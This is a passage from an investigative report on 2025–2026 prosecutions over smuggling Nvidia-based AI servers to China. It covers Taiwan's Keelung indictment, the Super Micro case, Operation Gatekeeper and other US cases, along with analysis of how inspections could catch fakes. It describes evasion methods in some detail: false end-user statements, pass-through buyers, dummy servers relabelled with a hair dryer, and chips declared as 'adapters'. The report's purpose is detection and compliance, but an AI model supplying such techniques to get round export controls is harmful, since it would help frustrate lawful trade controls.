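UDN's report on the indictment describes the shipments in enough detail to trace every server. It calls the two Chinese customers A and B.

| Left Taiwan | Servers | Route | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2026 | 16 | Direct to China | A |
| 30 January | 26 | Through Indonesia | B |
| 2 and 12 February | 24 | Through Indonesia | A |
| Before 11 April | 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong | B |
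| Never left | 56 | Declared for Japan | None |

The first three rows add up to 66 servers, which is all of the first two lots, and the last two rows add up to 64, which is all of the third. Customer A received 40 servers and customer B received 34, which matches Bloomberg's figures. UDN's other report dates the last Indonesian shipment to 24 February instead of 12 February, but the quantities are the same.

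The 16 servers that went straight to China are the most surprising, because their route did not hide the destination. False descriptions may have been enough to get them through customs. In May, Taiwan News reported that the first three suspects had given false information on customs declarations to play down the technology in the servers. The tariff code alone would probably not have exposed this.

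A server bound for Indonesia or Japan attracts less attention than one bound for China, and the Taiwanese declaration lists only the first stop. The Chens allegedly controlled the Japanese company that received the eight servers, so they could send the servers on to Hong Kong without having to deceive anyone in Japan.

After paying for the servers, Flying Tiger's two Chens allegedly made $21,205,531 from the 74 they resold, or about $287,000 per server. That is well below the price gap that traders reported in the spring, perhaps because most of the servers left in January and February, when Chinese prices may still have been lower. The Chinese customers or other middlemen may also have kept part of the gap.

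### How the export permit exposed the last lot

Customs officers stopped the scheme when Yu tried to send the remaining 56 servers to the same company in Japan. They noticed something irregular and told him he needed an export permit for strategic high-tech commodities. The permit requirement is Taiwan's own control on sensitive goods, separate from the US rules.

Under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act, an exporter must obtain such a permit for any item on a government list, which largely follows the European Union's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. The International Trade Administration, part of the economics ministry, issues the permits. The requirement covers exports to friendly countries as well as to China, so declaring Japan as the destination did not remove the need for a permit. The exporter must state in the application what the goods are and who will use them, and provide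 supporting documents.

Yu allegedly made those documents by cutting and pasting parts of pages from Super Micro's website. He filed them with the International Trade Administration, but the scheme was discovered before the agency had issued a permit. The servers stayed in Taiwan, where prosecutors seized them. The permit system worked here because officials with no stake in the sale saw the transaction while the servers were still in the country.

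Accounts differ on what first drew attention to Yu. One UDN report says his faked application exposed the whole case. Another says coast guard officers came across his false export papers by chance while investigating a drug-smuggling case. Both can be true if the coast guard was already watching Yu when customs stopped the 56 servers. If the coast guard did notice him first, the same scheme run by someone with no link to a drug case might have lasted longer.

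On 20 May investigators searched premises and arrested Yu, the head of Long Wins and Flying Tiger's president. To find out how Flying Tiger had obtained such servers, they traced the sales back to Super Micro's Taiwan unit, Albatron and Chief Telecom, and searched all three on 29 June. They arrested Chang in July.

In its *Taiwan Business Update* (2026), a letter to customers dated 1 July, Super Micro wrote that it had been giving information to the Taiwanese authorities for several months. It later told the Associated Press that the arrests of its two employees were due to its cooperation, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware credits prosecutors, rather than an audit by Super Micro, with uncovering the sales channel. The company may well have helped investigators identify its employees, but the published accounts trace the start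 of the case to the coast guard and customs.

### Why the charges are forgery and breach of trust

Selling Nvidia chips to China against US rules is not a crime in Taiwan, as AFP explains in The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026), so prosecutors had to find offences in Taiwanese law that covered the same conduct.

Penalties under the Foreign Trade Act depend on the destination. Exporting a listed item without a permit is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison if the government has restricted that item for the area where it is sent. For other destinations, the exporter normally faces a fine and may temporarily lose the right to trade. For China, the restricted items have long been mainly chip-making equipment, which probably explains why prosecutors did not use the Act against people who sent AI servers there.

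Taiwanese courts apply the Act to computer companies. The Taiwan High Court's *臺灣高等法院刑事判決 112年度上訴字第702號* concerns GIGAIPC, a subsidiary of the computer maker Gigabyte, which was prosecuted over the conduct of a sales manager who dealt with foreign customers. The judges found that the company had a duty to set up export-control procedures, train its staff and audit its exports, and they rejected appeals by both the prosecutors and the company. That reasoning would be hard to extend to Nvidia or Super Micro in the Keelung case, because they sold the servers inside Taiwan and Flying Tiger arranged the exports.

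Forgery is the simpler of the two charges. Flying Tiger's president allegedly signed a false end-user statement, and Yu allegedly faked the attachments to the permit application. Neither charge requires the court to decide whether it was legal to sell the servers in China.

Someone who handles another party's affairs commits breach of trust by violating their duty to that party, for gain or to cause harm, at that party's expense. The charge fits Chang and the two Super Micro managers, who owed a duty to their employers. Taiwanese law also allows prosecutors to charge outsiders who join in an employee's breach. The legal victims are therefore Nvidia and Super Micro, and prosecutors have to show that the scheme harmed them.

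Whether the sale harmed the companies may be the most contested part of the trial. The defence can point out that Super Micro received full payment for 130 servers and that both companies profited. Prosecutors reply, according to UDN, that the companies lost control over where their products went and suffered damage to their reputations and share prices. They add that customs began inspecting every shipment of those products, which delayed deliveries and left the companies owing penalties to customers. The penalties are the easiest of these harms to measure because they are invoiced.

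Both offences carry a maximum sentence of five years, which prosecutors have sought for Chang, the two Super Micro managers and the head of Long Wins. Reports of six years refer to the separate Albatron case, in which Ho, Lin and Lu are charged with aggravated breach of trust under the Securities and Exchange Act.

At the time of the indictment, AFP reported that lawmakers and experts wanted Taiwan to make exports of this kind a crime. If the export itself were a crime, prosecutors would not have to prove that Nvidia or Super Micro suffered a loss. The law would also cover a sale to China that the seller's management knowingly approved and documented honestly. The present charges cannot easily cover such a sale, because nobody would have betrayed the company or forged a document.

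## The Super Micro case and the dummy servers

Prosecutors in New York, unlike those in Keelung, could charge the export itself. On 19 March 2026 they unsealed an indictment accusing three people connected with Super Micro of conspiring to send its AI servers to China without a licence. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) calls the case by far the most significant crackdown on chip smuggling since the US restrictions began in 2022.

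Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro in 1993, sat on its board and ran its business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. He is not the Nvidia manager with the same surname in the Keelung case. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". Sun has pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges and Chang has not appeared in court, so the account below is largely the prosecutors' allegations.

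### The route through Company-1

*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes a scheme that used a Southeast Asian firm it calls only "Company-1". Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed Company-1's executives to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own sites in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1. A logistics firm then took them out of Super Micro's packaging and put them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips.

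A customs officer in the United States would have seen Super Micro moving its own goods to its own premises, and an officer in Taiwan would have seen it delivering them to a paying customer. The goods changed appearance only after they reached Company-1, when Super Micro no longer had them.

### What Company-1 bought and what went to China

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. News reports often give that figure as the size of the smuggling scheme, but prosecutors do not say that all of the servers went to China. They say that at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, went there between late April and mid-May 2025, after Super Micro assembled them in the United States.

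The total diverted is therefore between $510 million and $2.5 billion. It is probably well above $510 million, because that figure covers only part of the two years and only servers assembled in the United States. Prosecutors may have singled out those servers because one of the charges is conspiring to smuggle goods out of the country.

### Why a pass-through company works

Super Micro needed no licence to sell to Company-1, as long as Company-1 used the servers itself. Company-1 could offer the hidden buyers its name and address, sign the end-user papers, take delivery, and answer any questions about where the servers were.

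An established technology business suits this role better than a shell company, because a seller expects it to buy servers. Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm that had helped to launch Thailand's national AI cloud, and reported that Alibaba was among the final customers. Reuters could not verify this (*US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies any involvement and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON. Siam AI, the cloud company that grew out of OBON's project, also says it was not involved, but a person familiar with Siam AI told Bloomberg that OBON was one of Siam AI's server suppliers. If OBON is Company-1, some of its purchases may have been genuine, and it could have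 shown a working customer to an auditor who asked to see one.

Super Micro had a clear warning in its own accounts. Company-1 brought Super Micro nearly $100 million in revenue in the quarter ending in June 2024 and was at one point its eleventh most profitable customer. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) puts Company-1's share of Super Micro's revenue over 2024 and 2025 at 5%. Such fast growth was reason enough to check whether Company-1 had space and power for so many servers, although fast growth can be honest in a booming market.

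### The holds that Super Micro lifted

Super Micro's compliance team audited Company-1 in October 2024 and temporarily stopped shipments. It paused them again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold, and the $510 million of diversions began late that month. Import records that Bloomberg consulted show that OBON's purchases fell steeply after the 2024 hold and climbed in April and May 2025, just before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to require licences for Thailand. This timing supports Bloomberg's identification of OBON as Company-1 but does not prove it.

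*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment, describes how the defendants allegedly got past the compliance team. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to have the holds removed. They say Chang and Company-1's executives controlled access during audits, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. He also allegedly helped produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for what it was buying.

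An auditor can expose a false lease by telephoning the landlord. If Super Micro had kept the April hold until each data centre confirmed its lease directly, most of the $510 million of servers would probably have stayed in its warehouses. A hold also requires the buyer to provide proof before the goods move, while an audit after delivery can only establish that they have gone. Even a check before shipment is useless if the seller ignores the result. In a separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice says a chip maker tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand.

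### The audit of August 2025

Super Micro's compliance team ordered another review in the summer of 2025. Prosecutors say the real servers had left for China by then. They say the defendants and their associates put thousands of "dummy" servers, replicas that did not work, in the places where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real ones.

At least one auditor hardly looked at the staged servers. According to Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, Sun supplied photos and videos of them while the auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

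EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers in this audit in August 2025. Some summaries attribute the figure to an unspecified inspection. It is neither the number of servers the Commerce Department later inspected nor the number that went to China.

The count of 2,107 servers settled little. At an assumed average price of $300,000 a server, Company-1's $2.5 billion in purchases comes to about 8,300 servers, roughly four times as many. Some of the others may have been at different sites or outside the scope of the audit, but an auditor who started from Super Micro's sales records would have had to ask where they were. At the same price, $510 million buys 1,700 servers, so the "hundreds" that an FBI official mentions in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring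 to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* seems imprecise.

### The inspection of December 2025

Several days after the August visit, BIS asked Super Micro to hold all shipments to Company-1, and the request was still in force when prosecutors unsealed the indictment. The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection for December, and the group allegedly reused some of the August replicas for it.

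On 18 December, the day before the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker in a warehouse that Company-1 rented. They unboxed replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers, and repacked the replicas in Super Micro's boxes. Warm air softens the glue, so a sticker can be peeled off whole and reused. *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer* (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026) reported that the stickers came off the real machines. The prosecutors' announcement mentions only the boxes and the replicas, which fits better with their claim that the real servers were already gone.

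During the inspection, Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm representing Company-1. He also made false statements about the servers to the Commerce Department officer, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report. Prosecutors call the staging an "attempt" to pass the inspection and do not say that it succeeded. The footage gave them evidence of intent that the servers' disappearance alone could not have provided.

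### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to four conspiracy counts. Three match the March charges and concern export controls, smuggling and defrauding the United States. The fourth concerns obstruction of justice. His plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to 12 November, requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it. He is under home detention in New York and is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

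Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The export charge alone carries up to 20 years in prison. His trial was to start in November 2026, but the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed a federal grand jury subpoena to Super Micro and argued that the documents could help the defence. EconoTimes now gives 3 May 2027 as his next court date. Sun's plea does not establish Liaw's guilt, but Sun could become an important witness against him.

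Bloomberg reported in May that Chang had also pleaded not guilty. That appears to be a mistake, since Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reported in October that Chang had not appeared in court. EconoTimes reports that he lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

### Super Micro's defence

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. On the day of the indictment, the company suspended Liaw and Chang and cut ties with Sun, and none of the three now has any connection with it. In a letter that month, chief executive Charles Liang called the company a victim of schemes that had deceived its compliance team and federal authorities (Supermicro, 2026). An outside lawyer told Fortune (2026) that the allegations pointed to "serious compliance failures". Both descriptions can be true, because a company with weak compliance checks can still be the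 victim of a sophisticated fraud.

Two independent directors led an internal investigation with an outside law firm and forensic accountants. On 20 August Supermicro (2026) announced that the directors had found no evidence that any "current member of senior management" knew of the scheme. "Current" excludes Liaw, who had resigned. They also had not found that the company "directly sold" controlled products to "known restricted parties or locations". That is consistent with the indictment, because Company-1 was not on a restricted list and was the intermediary between Super Micro and the Chinese buyers.

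The company also said it had disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies, and had dismissed some of them. It did not explain what they had done. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) notes that the announcement left out the grand jury subpoena and the arrests in Taiwan. The Securities and Exchange Commission has also demanded documents about Super Micro's customers, including Company-1.

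Even fully clearing the current managers might not protect the company, because the law can treat an employee's knowledge as the company's, and Liaw was a senior vice president and a director. His lawyers and the company's will probably disagree over how much anyone else knew.

An earlier investigation shows how easily an internal review can miss a diversion. In 2024, after Super Micro's auditor resigned, a board member examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had evaded the rules or known of a diversion, although by the prosecutors' timeline the scheme was already under way. National Law Review's *Super Micro's Export Control Issues* (2026) explains that the 2024 review dealt largely with a different concern, possible shipments to Russia.

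### What an end-use check can prove

An end-use check after delivery, which the Commerce Department calls a post-shipment verification, usually begins with the seller's list of serial numbers. The inspector visits the declared site, counts the machines, compares some or all of them with the list and asks what they are used for. A full match is good evidence that those machines were there that day, but the check doesn't prevent the buyer from shipping them elsewhere the next day.

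An inspector learns much more from finding a listed server missing than from finding it present. If the buyer cannot say where it is, the seller has enough reason to stop the next delivery. But a full warehouse has several possible explanations, including replicas and real servers borrowed from someone else.

The fact that the servers were in a warehouse should itself have worried Super Micro's auditors, because AI servers lose value quickly and a company that has paid for them normally wants them running. An H100 server typically draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 2,107 such servers would need about 21 megawatts before cooling. Company-1 should have been able to name the data centre that had reserved that much power and explain why the servers were not there.

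### How many servers an inspector has to test

An inspector does not have to test every machine. Suppose a share f of the units is fake and the inspector picks n of them at random. Each pick is genuine with probability 1 − f, so the chance that all n are genuine is (1 − f)^n. The probability of picking at least one fake is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a tenth of the units are fake and the inspector picks 30 at random, the chance of picking at least one fake is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. The table shows this chance for other cases.

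| Share of units that are fake | 5 picks | 10 picks | 30 picks | 60 picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% | 95% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

The formula does not include the total number of servers, so 30 picks work about as well in a warehouse of 2,107 machines as in one of 500. The true probability is very slightly higher, because the formula allows for picking the same server twice and an inspector would not do that. If each test takes half an hour, 30 tests take about two working days, while testing all 2,107 servers would take around 130.

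Small diversions are much harder to catch. A buyer who replaces one server in a hundred has a better than even chance of going undetected in 60 tests. But that buyer gains far less, about 21 servers out of 2,107, and faces the same risk of being caught at every visit.

The inspector has to pick servers at random, by drawing serial numbers from the seller's list and asking to see those units. If the buyer chooses the units, or the inspector tests the pallets nearest the door, the buyer can pass the inspection by putting a few genuine servers where the inspector will look. Sun's photographs in August were a non-random sample of this kind.

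The same is true of sampling paperwork. If one in 20 Super Micro exports had gone to Company-1, a random sample of 11 transactions would have had only a 43% chance of including at least one of its orders. The sample in the 2024 review was not random, and an investigator who drew a Company-1 order would still have had to recognize that the documents were false.

### When the test cannot tell a replica from a server

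The formula gives the chance of picking a fake, which is the same as the chance of catching one only if the test always recognises it. Let d be the probability that the test exposes a replica. If the test is equally likely to succeed on each replica, regardless of how it did on the others, the probability of catching at least one becomes:

1 − (1 − d × f)^n

When d is zero, the result is zero no matter how many machines the inspector examines. An inspector who finds all 2,107 serial numbers on the list learns only that the stickers are correct.

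The formula can overstate how well a weak test works. With half the units fake, 30 picks and a d of 0.1, it gives a 79% chance of catching the fraud. But the replicas probably came from one supplier and looked alike, so an inspector fooled by one will probably accept them all. The chance of catching the fraud is then close to 10%, and a larger sample barely improves it. A better test would help much more.

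### Labels, power and surprise

Reading labels takes about a minute per machine and catches a careless buyer who has the wrong servers or too few, but not one who has the right labels. Labels that tear when peeled would be harder to move with a hair dryer, though a forger can print new ones. Opening the server is a better check if the inspector knows what should be inside. Supermicro's own *Made in the USA* (2024), a product brief about checking motherboards for tampering, says human visual inspection "is not infallible".

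Powering on a server is a far stronger test for dummies, because the replicas did not work, according to prosecutors. The inspector connects the machine, starts it and reads the serial numbers stored in its board and eight chips, which must match the manufacturer's records. If all the units that Super Micro's team counted in August were replicas, then f was 1, and trying to switch on any one of them would have exposed the problem.

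Starting the servers takes more preparation than reading their stickers. They are heavy and may need electrical connections that a warehouse lacks, so the inspector may have to bring equipment or have the chosen units moved under supervision. A genuine server can also fail to start because of a fault, so the inspector should open any that fails and treat it as a replica only if the parts are missing or fake.

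Turning the servers on will not expose a buyer who has borrowed real ones for the day unless the inspector also compares the serial numbers stored in them with the list. The inspector also has to be there in person and not depend on the buyer's hospitality. Sending two people from outside the sales department, at the seller's expense, would make it harder to arrange a "friendly" auditor.

A surprise visit leaves the buyer no time to prepare. That might have mattered a great deal in December, since Sun and the other broker were still changing labels the day before the inspection. An inspector who arrived a day earlier could have found replicas with the wrong numbers or no numbers. But the replicas had been available since August, and if the labels had already been right, a surprise visit would have added little to a check that consisted only of reading them.

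Unannounced inspections are more useful against a buyer who still has some genuine servers and could use a week's notice to bring back or borrow others. To inspect a warehouse in another country, US officials normally need the owner's consent and often the local government's cooperation. A seller can obtain the owner's consent in advance by writing a right to unannounced inspections into the sales contract. Super Micro could have demanded that right from Company-1 in April 2025, before lifting the hold.

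## Chips exported from the United States under false papers

Company-1 in the Super Micro case was a foreign buyer, but in four other US prosecutions, most of the people ordering the chips were in the United States. They bought from American sellers, misstated the goods or the destination, and shipped or tried to ship the chips to China through a third country. One of them, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu, has pleaded guilty. The charges against the others described here are allegations.

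| Case | Goods | Route | False statement | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, including failed attempts | Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong, with some loads declared for Canada | Chips described as "adapters" | A detained load, then information about a warehouse |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100 chips exported, two later loads stopped | Malaysia, then Thailand | Destination | Not disclosed |
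| Zheng, Kelly and English | Orders for 750 and 500 servers, neither completed | Thailand | Thai end users | Nvidia and Super Micro reported it |
| Greg Lui | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | End users outside China | Not disclosed |

### What an export declaration contains

Anyone exporting goods from the United States normally has to file a declaration called Electronic Export Information. It lists the exporter, the recipient and the country of final destination. It also gives the goods' description, tariff code, quantity, weight and value, shows whether they need a licence, and has a field for their export control classification number, such as 3A090.

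Exporters must file export information for goods worth $2,500 or more, and for goods of any value that need a licence, according to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement from Operation Gatekeeper. The exporter or its freight forwarder usually files through the Automated Export System, which US Customs and Border Protection runs. Knowingly filing false information is a federal crime.

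The system can reject a declaration with missing or incompatible entries, but it cannot check whether a crate holds what the exporter says. Customs officers open only a small share of exports. A shipment with a false declaration therefore has a good chance of leaving the country, but the declaration stays in the database, where BIS agents can search for it later.

Describing AI chips as something else, such as adapters, also hides the need for a control code. An exporter must give the code for AI chips even when the destination requires no licence, but can lawfully leave the classification field blank for real adapters and state that no licence is required.

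### The "adapters" in New Jersey

US prosecutors in Houston announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and his company, Hao Global, exported or tried to export $160 million of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and others falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

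It is unclear how much of the $160 million arrived. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, according to the local outlet Covering Katy. But Covering Katy describes the $160 million as a separate amount that the authorities stopped, whereas the Justice Department's figure includes completed exports.

The Wire China reports that in February 2025 BIS detained a shipment that Hsu tried to export through Atlanta, and that he then switched to a network of Chinese-run warehouses around New York. In *Criminal Complaint*, O'Neill (2025), another BIS agent, alleges that the real job of workers at these warehouses was to cover Nvidia's labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. The organisers called the workers "engineers", and their supposed job was to "test and inspect" the goods. Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in Brooklyn, allegedly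 hired them. One worker told agents that he had done four or five such jobs for Gong, who paid him in cash or by cheque, and that the new labels were always waiting at the warehouse. He had seen videos explaining that such products could not go to China, and he suspected that the work "was not a good thing".

On 10 May 2025 agents received information that chips in a New Jersey warehouse were bound for China. A representative of the logistics company leasing the warehouse told them that it held 14 pallets and 26 more were on the way. The customer's orders typically gave the number, weight and size of the pallets but left out the usual description of the contents. The omission could have prompted the company to ask questions, especially since its representative had seen Nvidia's name on the goods.

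Two days later an undercover agent saw two workers changing labels and asked why. One worker said it was for "export purposes". The new labels described the circuit boards as "Adapter Group", and someone had put fresh tape over the anti-tampering tape on the boxes. Agents also found an invoice for 100 H200 chips that listed an Australian buyer and Australia as the final destination. On 13 May they removed 40 pallets of goods worth more than $30 million. The average value was more than $750,000 a pallet, far more than ordinary adapters would be worth.

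### What gave the declarations away

Agents then searched the Automated Export System for filings by the New York shipping company that normally collected the relabelled goods. The company had been filing declarations for "adapters" since 12 March. The search and a visit to the exporter's address turned up several inconsistencies.

| Entry | What the filings contained | Why it was suspicious |
|---|---|---|
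| Description | "Adapter group", "adapter module" or "adapter board" | It matched the false labels in the warehouse |
| Classification | Nothing | Lawful for ordinary adapters but not for AI chips |
| Licence | "No license required" | Correct for AI chips staying in Canada, false if they were going to China |
| Final destination | An air freight facility near Toronto's airport | Such a facility forwards goods and has no use for them itself |
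| Exporter | A company with a Colorado address | The address was a co-working space where nobody knew the company |
| Contact | An employee of a technology company in Shenzhen | The exporter was supposed to be American |

Few honest exporters would combine an address where nobody knows them, a contact at a company in China and a final destination that only forwards goods. Agents also found no valid bank account or business activity for the Colorado company. A blank classification field alone proves little, because most exports are not sensitive, and a freight facility can be a legitimate intermediate stop.

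The carrier's bill of lading from mid-March covered three pallets with 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group" and named a Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient. If this load was among those declared for Toronto, anyone who compared the bill with the declaration would have seen that the destinations conflicted.

The filings continued for at least two months, and the agents carried out their search only after visiting the warehouse. An automatic alert for new exporters who name a freight facility as the final destination could have prompted an earlier check. It would also stop some legitimate shipments, so customs would do better to hold only the expensive shipments it flags.

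### A seizure mistaken for a theft

The people expecting the chips did not know that the government had them and thought the undercover agent had stolen them. In a letter, a lawyer demanded the goods from the warehouse's owner. A man who said he had arranged the letter then offered the agent $1 million to release the chips. An honest owner of the chips would probably have called the police rather than offer to pay someone he thought was a thief.

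The man wanted the goods inspected before he paid, and he sent the agent the names of six people to do it. At least four of them worked for a Virginia technology company run by Benlin Yuan. The company's parent is in Beijing. The inspectors' inventory listed 91 H200 boards, or 728 chips at eight per board, and included photographs of boards with SANDKYAN labels. The inventory is strong evidence that whoever wrote it knew the "adapters" were H200 boards.

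Yuan allegedly agreed to ensure that the inspectors did not mention China, and helped plan a false story for BIS. He also allegedly told an employee not to put fake labels on a separate batch of chips because the labels might look suspicious. The employee removed Nvidia's labels and did not replace them.

US smuggling law also covers people who buy, hide or move goods before export, if they know the export will be illegal. Prosecutors could therefore bring charges over chips that never left New Jersey. Seizing goods this early keeps them out of China, but prosecutors then have to prove where the goods were going. In the New Jersey case, much of that proof came from the undercover agent's conversations and the group's own messages. Letting a shipment continue might reveal the buyer, but the chips could be lost.

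Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. Yuan faces up to 20 years and Gong up to 10. Both were in custody when the Justice Department announced the case.

### The property company that bought AI chips

Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, never took part in a property deal. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) says two of the four defendants, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned and controlled the company and used it as a front. The group allegedly found customers in China before placing orders through Janford and another American company, according to Fortune (2025).

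SFist (2025) reports that the first two shipments took 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the next two, which were to carry ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 H200 chips through Thailand. Prosecutors say the defendants lied about where the chips were going and created fake contracts. The group received more than $3.89 million from China.

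A seller that looked up Janford would have had good reason to ask why a property company needed AI chips. But one of its alleged suppliers, Brian Raymond, was also a defendant. Prosecutors say Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, knowingly supplied chips for the scheme. To catch this, the chip maker would have had to check Raymond's customers as well as Raymond.

The government has not said publicly how it found the scheme. It arrested all four defendants in November 2025 and is seeking to keep the 50 H200 chips through forfeiture. It cannot recover the first two shipments this way because investigators found out about them too late.

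### The order that failed before export

The case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English concerns an order that never reached a customs declaration. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, English claimed to represent a Thai company when he ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company in October 2023. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

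The seller became suspicious when English asked it to copy Zheng and Kelly into emails about a compliance review. It replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai buyer on the list. The chip maker then failed to verify the end user, and the sale fell through. In April, English tried to order 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, but that order failed too.

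The defendants' messages may be stronger evidence against them than the certificates. When Kelly wrote that the seller wanted more details about English's company, including its customers and revenue, English replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier. In a later exchange, which prosecutors have quoted in their case, Zheng told Kelly to remove every mention of China from a message meant to recruit partners. When Kelly said he had already told others much the same, Zheng answered that nobody could use mere talk as evidence against them.

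Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off law enforcement, according to The Daily Signal's account of the criminal complaint. Nvidia told CRN, for *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, that the complaint showed its checks on buyers worked well. The checks worked on these two orders, although English made them easier by introducing a man from a Chinese company. Company-1, which allegedly used false leases, got much further. Authorities arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and the other two defendants surrendered three days later.

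### Testing the value of Greg Lui's servers

The largest of the four cases concerns Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. A grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest two days later. Prosecutors accuse him of buying servers in 2023 and 2024 with documents that named permitted users outside China, and then sending them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Exporting the servers to either country did not require a US licence.

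In January 2024 Lui allegedly emailed an associate that a Malaysian company wanted 70 servers. Later that month he ordered 27 from an American manufacturer. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) identifies them as H100 servers. STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026) gives the price as about $7.614 million, so each server cost:

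$7,614,000 ÷ 27 = $282,000

For a rough comparison, the 750 servers English ordered averaged about $227,000 each, but 150 of them had no controlled chips and were probably cheaper. Even if those 150 had cost nothing, the other 600 would have averaged no more than about $283,000. The two orders may have involved different models, but they give investigators a rough idea of what a server of this class should cost.

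If an exporter had declared Lui's 27 servers as ordinary computers worth $10,000 each, the total would have been $270,000, about $7.3 million below the purchase price, and the manufacturer's invoice would have shown that the declared value was false. If the exporter had kept the false description but declared the real price, a customs officer would have wondered why ordinary computers cost $282,000 each. The officer could also divide the value by the weight. An H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so at the real price it is worth roughly $2,200 a kilogram, compared with about $330 for a 30-kilogram server worth $10,000.

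This test can expose false descriptions and values, but not a false destination. The packing list for Lui's shipment to Kuala Lumpur correctly described 27 servers with controlled chips and included a note that they could not go to China without a licence. Prosecutors allege that the lie was about who would receive the servers, so a declaration with the correct goods and price would have passed the test.

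The payments gave anyone who saw them a better reason to ask who the real customer was. Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia. That would buy about 624 servers at $282,000 each, far more than a shipping company is likely to need.

Payments can also contradict a declaration. The Justice Department says that ALX Solutions, another California exporter, sent at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of the companies named as recipients paid ALX, which instead received money from Hong Kong and China. Customs could not have seen this in the declarations, which do not identify the payer, but a bank or an investigator with access to the exporter's accounts could have noticed it.

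Lui faces one count each of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money, with a combined maximum of 50 years in prison, according to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*. Prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail, NDTV Profit reports. An FBI official said Lui had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government, but the account of the 27 servers describes the buyer only as based in China.

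The most direct evidence about those servers is a March 2024 email in which one of Lui's alleged associates told a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone on to China. The US government has not said when it learned of the email or what the official did with it. Earthmade kept receiving money from the Malaysian shipping companies until October. If the official had passed the email to BIS at once, BIS could have warned American manufacturers about Earthmade while the company was still buying.

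## Megaspeed, and what customs records can show

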